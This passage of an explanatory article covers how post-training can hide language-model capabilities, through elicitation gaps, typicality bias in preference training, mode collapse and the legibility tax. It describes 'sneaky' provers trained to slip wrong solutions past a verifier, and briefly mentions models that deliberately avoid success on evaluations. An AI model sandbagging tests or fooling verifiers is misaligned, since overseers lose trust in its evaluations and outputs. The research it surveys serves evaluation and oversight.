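# How Style and Safety Tuning Affect the Visibility of Unfamiliar AI Capabilities

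## What it means for training to hide a capability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are language models, in two broad steps. First, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous body of writing. Then the developers train it further so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, stays polite, writes readably and declines to help with dangerous things.

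The second step of training changes which of the model's possible outputs people see. This mostly helps, since a raw text predictor is hard to use for practical work, and some later training adds abilities it lacked. But the same training may also hide correct answers because they look strange or resemble something the developers want the model to withhold. Someone who then tests the model sees it fail and may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. This mistake matters to anyone who relies on such tests, especially those who use them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

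### How developers make an assistant

The first step produces a *base model*, a language model whose only training so far is the prediction of text. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token which really came next receives a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* gives the probability of that answer:

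p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The program usually generates text by drawing each token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. This kind of training rewards truth only to the extent that people wrote true things. A base model given an exam question may answer it or may write more exam questions.

*Post-training* covers everything after that. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. It is still trained to predict text, but a much narrower kind, and training rewards resemblance to the examples. In *preference training*, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers of the preferred sort more probable. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this by reinforcement learning against a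 second model trained to predict the judges' verdicts, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses the comparisons directly. Both methods reward the judge's approval, which follows correctness well when the judge can check the answer but less well otherwise.

Safety training applies the same techniques to requests for harmful help, paired with example refusals or with judgements that favour declining. Many developers also run reinforcement learning on problems whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The reward then depends on the result, not on anyone's opinion of the style. Developers order and mix these stages differently, and all of them affect the finished assistant.

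Correctness is therefore only one of several things that affect how likely a model is to give a particular answer. A correct answer can still score badly because it doesn't resemble what people write, or because people who didn't expect it disapprove of it.

### Move 37

The best-known example of something correct but unfamiliar comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a common type of move, but placed it on the fifth line, farther from the edge of the board than players normally do. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

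AlphaGo's design makes it possible to say how unusual the move was. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version that had beaten the European champion a few months before. They first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict which move a strong human player would make, and it predicted correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and from such games a further network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match a search procedure looks ahead, at each step following the move with the largest value of

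Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average estimated result of the continuations tried so far after move *a* in position *s*, P is the probability that the human-trained network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that humans would hardly ever play starts with almost no bonus, so the search may try only a few continuations after it. If those turn out well, though, Q rises and the search returns to the move.

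Google's account of the match put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, looked up the program's calculations after the game, and according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), the figure came from its training on human moves. This confirms the number, but both accounts trace back to the team that built the program, and the number is a network's estimate, not a count of human games. It means only that a human would very rarely play the move. Google gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to his only win.

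Judging by later, stronger Go programs, move 37 was sound but probably did not decide the game, although Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer adds that the evaluation of the position hardly changes through the move and that other moves were about as good. He also reports that a recent KataGo network, trained on an enormous number of games against itself, gave the move a probability of about 25% before any search, some 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's human-trained network. The ratio is only rough because the two networks differ in more than their training data, but a difference that large is hard to explain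 except by the standard each network learned from.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows that human likeness and correctness are separate, since a move can be very unlike human play and still be good. Preference training played no part in this case. No judge rated AlphaGo's moves for manner, and the program played move 37 in public, so nothing was hidden. Because the rules of Go determine who wins, training could establish that the move was sound. Most questions that people ask an assistant have no such test, and training may have only a judge's impression to rely on. Such impressions can be wrong, and the commentators in Seoul at first thought move 37 was a mistake. *Unfamiliar behaviour* is behaviour that human judges rarely see and do not expect, whether or not it is correct. Much of it is wrong, which is why judges distrust it.

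### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A test score depends on both whether a model could do a task if it were trying to and whether it would try. *When can we trust model evaluations?*, an essay on testing AI systems, separates these into two questions that need different tests.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines capability and propensity without using "trying", an awkward word for a program. It treats both as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. An untouched glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. For a model, the paper writes the probability of a behaviour *v* as p(v | π, θ), where π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. A *capability* is a disposition whose probability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum.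 A *propensity* is one whose probability varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or hints that someone is watching. The score on a fixed set of questions is performance, which is what these dispositions produced under one set of conditions, rather than either disposition itself.

A *hidden capability* is a task that a model can do under some reasonable conditions but does not do, or does much worse, in ordinary use. A prompt that already contains the answer is not a reasonable condition, but it is debatable whether long retraining counts as one.

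*Elicitation* means any method of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between its score after elicitation and its score in ordinary use. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems when a user simply asks, and 55 after an expert has worked on the prompt, the gap is 25 points. Such gaps can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that research has found improvements comparable to using five to twenty times as much computation in training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

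Researchers disagree somewhat over what elicitation measures. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the result of a capability evaluation as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve, but acknowledges that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question". Voudouris and colleagues object to hunting for prompts that provoke a behaviour, because it samples a tiny, hand-picked region of possible situations and so produces anecdotes instead of the systematic variation that measurement needs. When the question is only whether an ability is hidden, their objection matters mainly when a model fails. A model that solves fresh problems well above the rate of guessing under even one reasonable prompt can solve them, but a model that fails under every prompt the testers thought of might succeed under another, which would make the upper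 bound too low.

A gap can also have causes other than post-training. Some elicitation methods give the model a calculator or a web browser, so part of the gap comes from the tool. Base models can also have gaps. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares measuring language ability from the model's probabilities with measuring it by prompting the model with a question. In the languages with the most training text, the probability method's accuracy was 0.473 higher than the prompting method's for the base version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the number of weights), but only 0.070 higher for the version with 27 billion. After post-training, the probability method still did better in 89.3% of the combinations of language and model size in that group of languages. But the size of the gap before post-training predicted its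 size afterwards fairly well, with a correlation of 0.603. On this task, a good part of the ability that stays hidden in the assistant was already hard to get from the base model by prompting.

### Three explanations of a missing behaviour

An assistant may fail at a task that results from its base model, or from a cleverer prompt, suggested it could do. The ability may still be present, but post-training has made the model unlikely to display it. Training may instead have damaged the ability, so that the assistant does the task worse under any conditions. Or the model may never have had the ability, and the earlier evidence was luck or was misread. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the model under different conditions, because a single failed test is consistent with all three.

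| | Change the prompt | Draw many samples | Change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present but not shown** | Some reasonable prompt brings performance back | Correct answers appear more often than guessing would produce them | A little further training restores the ability, even on kinds of problem absent from the training examples |
| **Damaged by training** | Performance stays below that of the earlier stage, whatever the prompt | Correct answers remain rarer than at the earlier stage | Recovery takes substantial retraining, though perhaps less than learning from nothing |
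| **Never there** | No prompt helps unless it gives the answer away | Success stays at the rate of guessing, at every stage of training | Improvement comes only at the pace of new learning |

The simplest change is to ask outright. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examines solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, in story and problem-solving tasks. Three models produced such content in 80–87% of cases when the prompt explicitly called for it. That fits the first row of the table, and it looks more like propensity than capability, since the request made the content welcome without making the task any easier. However, the percentages are descriptive tallies from a supplementary check. They show that the models can produce the content but don't measure how often they would do so unasked.

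If a correct answer has probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At *p* = 1 in 10,000, a hundred tries give about a 1% chance and ten thousand give about 63%, so an ability can remain after post-training and still go undetected in any test of normal size. Repeated tries can also suggest an ability the model lacks. On a multiple-choice question with four options, pure guessing produces at least one right answer in ten tries 94% of the time, so one right answer in ten is not evidence that the model can solve the problem.

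Changing the weights is the most powerful intervention, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because training that reveals an ability and training that teaches it can produce the same score. The amount of training and the model's performance on problems unlike the examples help to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning can also miss an ability, because there is nothing to reward if the model never produces the right behaviour. *When can we trust model evaluations?* discusses this problem in models that deliberately avoid success. It can also arise without any such intent, when earlier tuning has made the right behaviour very rare.

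Researchers can also look inside the model, but the information they find there is not necessarily an ability. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of four mid-sized models to identify which capabilities a user's request called for, then compared the results with what the models said. The gap between the two holds for one fixed prompt format, according to the study's limitations section, and other prompts or further training might get the models to name the same capabilities. The experiments also did not test whether the models use this information when they act.

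Damage is harder to demonstrate than concealment because every reasonable attempt to recover the capability must fail. The multilingual study suggests that the two behave differently. Across six model families, the gap between probabilities and prompted answers followed the language more consistently (a correlation of 0.412) than did "alignment tax", the performance lost through post-training (0.206). Alignment tax depended more on the model family, though both correlations are modest. The same round of tuning may also both hide and damage a capability, making a correct answer less likely to appear and the model somewhat worse at finding it. When an ability seems to be missing after tuning, it is therefore hard to tell how much is still there, how much the training destroyed, and how much the model never had.

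## How preference training favours the familiar answer

Judges comparing two answers to the same question respond to more than correctness, and may choose one just because it reads like a typical answer. Preference training can turn a slight preference among judges into a large difference in what the finished assistant writes. The method's mathematics is simple enough to calculate how much better an unfamiliar answer must be to win.

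### From comparisons to a tuned model

Judges disagree with one another, so developers collect a great many comparisons and fit a statistical model to them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score *r*, called its reward, and relates the scores to the judges' choices by

P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. In RLHF, a *reward model* that predicts the judges' verdicts computes such a score for any answer, including answers that no judge has read.

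The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with, the *reference model*. Without the penalty, training would favour any odd text that the reward model happened to overrate. If π stands for the tuned model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, training tries to maximise

average reward of π's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

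KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the tuned model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

To find the best π, imagine moving a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The move gains r(A) − r(B) in reward and costs β times the difference between ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the maximum no such move pays, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same number for every answer. Solving for π gives

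π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

Dividing by β magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of only 0.23 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer over the other by ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges pick the answer with that lead just 56% of the time. A preference too slight for a small survey of judges to detect can therefore change the odds in the model's output tenfold if training reaches the exact maximum, which real training only approximates.

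DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives an answer's reward as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the assistant on the judges' choices.

The solution never sets a probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof that the maximum is unique and leaves some probability on every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. The proof is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because a probability of one in a billion is also above zero. The proof does show that preference training of this kind can make an answer very unlikely but not impossible. This holds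 only while the penalty is in place, and some developers leave it out of later reinforcement learning.

### Adding a taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the judges' choices contain a systematic lean, which they call *typicality bias*: at equal correctness, judges prefer the more predictable text. They start from psychology. People tend to like what they have met often, and they tend to take text that is easy to process as truer and better. To put this into the mathematics, the paper needs a number for how familiar a text is, and it uses the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives the text, since a base model has learned what people usually write. The reward then becomes

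r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.) Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) · ln π_ref(y | x))

and, since exp((α/β) · ln π_ref) is just π_ref raised to the power α/β,

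π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β).

Without the bias, equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. The bias raises those proportions to a power greater than one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The effect is stronger when β is smaller.

The paper's derivation is simplified in that it uses the same π_ref for the penalty and for familiarity. In practice, the penalty usually refers to the supervised fine-tuned model, while the bias favours text that is typical for the base model. With two different models, the tuned probability is proportional to the fine-tuned model's probability times the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. Preference training still pushes toward familiar text, but it starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already changed.

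### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model, also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with α estimated at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. When they used all 28,283 pairs and corrected statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

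The paper also examined four other preference collections with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker support because the answers in each pair were not matched for correctness, and better answers may be more probable. GPT-4 also judged one of the four collections, and model judges may not share people's tastes.

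The main estimate could be too high. Helpfulness includes clarity and good organisation, which may go together with predictable wording, so part of α may reflect a reward for real quality that the correctness rating leaves out. Length may also be a confounder, because the regression for α doesn't control for it. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, found that people chose the longer of two outputs 62% of the time. Longer texts can also look more predictable per word, because the opening words are the hardest to predict and make up a smaller share of a long text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they scored short stories without the prompt in front, and a one-word "story", "Silence", came out as extremely unpredictable. If Zhang and colleagues' measure is affected by length in a similar way, a preference for long answers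 would show up as a preference for familiar ones.

The estimate also differs from the formula in its units. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability *per token*, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to only 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale, so putting 0.57 into the power formula gives unrealistic results for long answers. The bias can still be large, because the whole-answer probabilities of long texts differ by enormous factors. In the pairs of stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini gave to one family of model judges, the average difference was 0.40 per token in natural logarithms. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds in favour of the more familiar story by exp(0.57 × 0.40 / 0.1), or about ten, whatever the length.

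### Two answers and a threshold

The formula's effect is easiest to see in one-token answers, where the two scales coincide. Suppose a question has two equally good one-token answers, and the reference model gives the familiar one with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. With illustrative values of α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 5.7 = 6.7, so odds of 2 to 1 become 2^6.7, or about 104 to 1. The less familiar answer's probability falls from 1/3 to just under 1%, even though the judges had no objection to it.

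The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the exponent is 1.57 and the less familiar answer keeps about 25%. At 100 tokens per answer, with the rescaled α of 0.0057 and β at 0.1, the same 2-to-1 odds would hardly change and the less familiar answer would keep about 32%. The example shows how the mechanism works and how severe it can get, but it does not measure any actual assistant.

In that example nothing is lost except variety. The more serious case is a correct answer competing with a wrong one that looks more natural. Let the wrong answer be R times more probable in the reference model, and let Δ be the lead in true quality that the correct answer has. After training, the odds in favour of the correct answer are

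(1/R)^(1 + α/β) · exp(Δ/β),

and these exceed one only if

Δ > (α + β) · ln R.

For R = 10 and the same α and β, the threshold is 0.67 × 2.30, or about 1.54. Without the bias it would be 0.23. At a lead of 1.54, judges who cared only about quality would pick the correct answer 82% of the time. Biased judges pick it only 56% of the time, because their preference for the familiar answer cancels most of that lead.

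If the quality lead is under α ln R, here 1.31, the judges on the whole prefer the wrong answer, and training makes the correct answer even rarer relative to it. Between 1.31 and the threshold of 1.54, the correct answer becomes relatively more common but remains less common than the wrong one. The threshold grows with the logarithm of R, so even a very unfamiliar answer can come out ahead if its quality lead is large enough. At R = 10,000, the odds that Google gave for AlphaGo's move 37, the lead would have to be about 6.2, large enough that unbiased judges would prefer the correct answer 998 times in 1,000.

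In practice, Δ is only the lead that judges notice. When judges cannot check an answer, a correct one may have no visible lead, and then any positive α is enough to favour a more familiar answer over it.

### The objective as a rival cause

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards familiar answers to the training objective rather than the judges. The objective is to maximise average reward, with no credit for variety. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, shrinks towards zero, the best model always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's probability, so that good but rare outcomes count for more and the model ends up giving outcomes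 in proportion to their reward.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites GX-Chen and colleagues, who also found that common combinations of reward and penalty have concentrated solutions, so the penalty alone does not preserve the reference model's variety.

The two explanations are compatible. When rewards are exactly equal and the penalty is in place, the solution formula returns the reference model's proportions unchanged, so the objective alone doesn't narrow the range of answers. But learned rewards are never exactly equal. At β = 0.1, an accidental reward lead of 0.23 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by ten, and that lead may go to a strange answer as easily as to an ordinary one. The objective therefore explains why small differences in reward become large differences in probability, but only typicality bias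 explains why unfamiliar answers regularly lose. Evidence that models repeat themselves supports the first claim but has little bearing on the second.

Character names in AI-written fiction are one example. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that the same few names kept recurring, prominently Elara and Elias. They cite typicality bias as a cause. But some of these names are far more common in model output than in human writing, so a judge's preference for what people usually write is unlikely to favour them. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. That looks more like copying from the training examples than a preference for the familiar.

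### Which stage narrows the output

Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model repeatedly answers a prompt with nearly the same few answers. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, gave an early report of it based on 4,374 stories by three successive OpenAI models. Each prompt asked for an author of a particular background, but the newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept returning to the same names and plots regardless of the author requested. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause. The pattern was much weaker in text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF, so preference training does not always produce such a strong collapse. OpenAI did not release the intermediate versions needed to identify the cause.

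Open models allow a better test, because their developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues used the Tulu 3 family, built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and had each copy continue poems. They scored variety by converting the poems to vectors that represent meaning and measuring the average distance between them. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. The DPO model could still produce much of the lost variety, scoring around 30% when a prompt asked for several poems with their probabilities.

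Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a larger comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks ranging from summarising to fiction. Two versions of the model went through the same kinds of training with different data. The "Think" version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, while the "Instruct" version was trained on a broader mixture.

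| Share of the base model's variety | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in DPO | Left after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 4% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 23% | 39% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the larger share of the lost variety in all three rows, even in the data from the paper that attributes the loss to preference judgements. In Think, little variety was left for DPO to remove after the supervised stage. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because that version started from the Think model after its supervised stage, then regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when it trained on the broader data. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed the averages by only about 5 points in either direction. When the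 developers applied it directly to the base model, without the other two stages, the resulting model kept 93% of the base model's variety.

The answers narrowed in meaning more than in wording. On fiction prompts, the Think model's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories grew more alike. Turning off the model's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the format of the answers was not the cause.

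A model's stories can be uniform without being predictable, since it could tell one very odd story every time. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability directly by using the base model of one family to score stories written by another. Compared with stories from the base model, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. If typicality bias were strong in these two families' preference data, DPO should have made their stories more predictable to an outside base model, but it made them very slightly less so. However, each family's fully trained model, relative to its own base model, assigned higher probability to the stories written after DPO than to those written before. This suggests a house style more than a return to ordinary human writing. The results come from only ten story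 prompts and from models that are small by current standards.

In other work, the main loss of variety comes later. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it so much that, for 40 to 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers meant the same thing. Skobelev and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues found less variety in summaries after RLHF but no meaningful difference in instruction following. These findings don't fit one simple account of how each stage affects variety. Differences in training data may explain this, since the same method gave different results when applied to different data in the two Olmo versions.

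The loss of variety is easier to explain in supervised fine-tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that the model learns the range of the examples along with their quality. If the examples cover few themes, a model that imitates them well will too. In their experiments, models that fitted the examples more closely gave less varied output, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models told more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training but less varied ones afterward, perhaps because larger models imitate the examples more accurately.

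### Models that vary too much, and narrowing that reverses

Springer and colleagues largely prevented this narrowing by changing the training method. They attached short notes on topic and other content to the pretraining documents. During fine-tuning, they taught the model how to write an answer from such notes without changing how it chose them. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. The method has to begin in pretraining, so it cannot repair an existing assistant.

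Skobelev and colleagues question whether "too narrow" is the right description, since it needs a standard, and they use human variety as theirs. They divide how often two answers drawn from the model agree by how often two people agree, so a ratio of 1 matches human variety and anything higher is too uniform. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four small assistants had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those of human programmers, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

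They then fine-tuned all four models on human survey answers. Training on a small number of examples could widen the gap between a model and people. On one survey, the model that had started near the human level at first became more than twice as uniform as people. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. The programming results also moved toward the human level, both those that had started above it and those that had started below.

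This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow the range of a model's answers. It is much weaker evidence against typicality bias, because the models learned from answers sampled from a whole population, not from judgements about which answer is better. The paper also notes that the distortions built into preference training persist however much preference data there is. The experiments leave open whether fine-tuning uncovered anything the models already had, since several thousand human answers may instead have taught them how opinions are distributed.

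The character names are a clearer case of recovery, because nobody retrained the models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had each model write its story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program picked one set, avoiding names that had come up often. The chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Forbidding the usual names worked badly, because the models began overusing other names. The models could already supply more varied names, but rarely did so in response to an ordinary request.

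### Less variety is not yet less ability

A drop in variety shows only that probability has moved from some answers to others, and on many questions it has moved away from mistakes. A base model that gives sixteen different results for one sum has more variety than an assistant that gives the right result sixteen times. Little is lost if an assistant stops telling one of two equally good jokes about coffee, because it can still tell the other.

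Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of loss on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. On a single attempt at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% and the Think model 93%. With sixteen attempts per problem, every model in the study solved 94 to 97% of the problems at least once. Post-training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems the base model could already solve.

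On other tasks, more of the lost variety was variety among correct answers. This share was 38% for short programming problems and 83% for instructions with checkable rules, such as a required format. Even on these tasks, the models still did the work but no longer showed some of the correct ways to do it.

Training hides an ability when it suppresses every correct answer the model would otherwise have given. This happens when the correct answer falls below the threshold and a familiar mistake ranks above it. Measures of variety cannot detect this, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores the same as one that always gives the same right answer.

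## The accuracy cost of readable solutions

When judges cannot tell which answer is right, they may prefer a familiar mistake to a correct answer. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding models for *legibility*, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can check a solution. But the same reward can steer a model away from harder-to-follow methods that are right more often.

Suppose a model's solutions are correct with probability *p*, and a judge accepts correct solutions with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The judge then approves a share of the solutions equal to

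p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + p·(a − b).

Training on approval can raise the approval rate by making more solutions correct, by making correct ones easier to recognise, or by making wrong ones easier to mistake for correct. A change that makes correct solutions easier to recognise can also make fewer solutions correct. For example, suppose an unusual method is right 90% of the time, but the judge accepts only half of its correct solutions. A plainer method is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions from either, approval is 47% for the unusual method and 69% for the plain one. Training on approval then favours the plain method, which is wrong three times as often. This can happen without any typicality bias, because the judge cannot follow the unusual method.

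### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured this conflict at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems. Each problem has a known numerical answer, so a program can check the result while people or other models check the working. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number.

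The alternative was a *prover-verifier game*. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The game aims for both completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and accepted, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write. The sneaky role supports soundness by continually giving the verifier errors designed to get past it.

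Training runs in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its examples come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, so it also trains on tricks that worked before. The prover then restarts from its original weights and trains against the updated verifier.

The most successful reward rule gave the verifier's opinion a surprising amount of weight. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. For the helpful prover the reward is

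- +V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is correct,
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is wrong,
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the answer is correct.

A wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average therefore gets −0.3, while a correct solution that scores below average gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first and gave every wrong answer in the helpful role a fixed low reward. This rule worked less well, probably because solutions in the two roles drifted into different styles and the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

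To test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easy for people to check, the researchers gave 75 contractors a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and 45 seconds to judge each one. They collected 15,983 judgements, after removing four contractors who did no better than chance. People judged the starting model's solutions fairly reliably. They became slower and less accurate on the correctness-only model's solutions, especially for questions that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round, and by the end they were as legible as the starting model's.

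### The legibility tax

Making solutions more legible limited the gain in accuracy. The helpful prover became much more accurate than the starting model but stayed well behind the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They show the accuracies in graphs, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Together these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%, though this estimate relies on rounded numbers.

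The 20 missing points are improvement that the model did not make. Accuracy rose from about 40% to 60%, so nothing in the experiment suggests that the game damaged an ability. The game could have hidden the extra ability, or that ability may never have developed. Kirchner and colleagues did not try to recover the missing points with other prompts or further training, so their result does not show which happened.

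Some of the loss of accuracy probably comes from the set-up. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model given different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky prover changed their shared weights. The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest led them to overestimate the loss. They tested only one set of fairly easy problems with standard kinds of solution, so the size of the loss on other problems is unknown.

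The loss of accuracy also depends on the verifier's size. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, the game became unstable and produced weak solvers whose writing was hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. A verifier that large can follow almost anything the prover writes, so training does little to make the prover's writing simpler.

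### A separate translator

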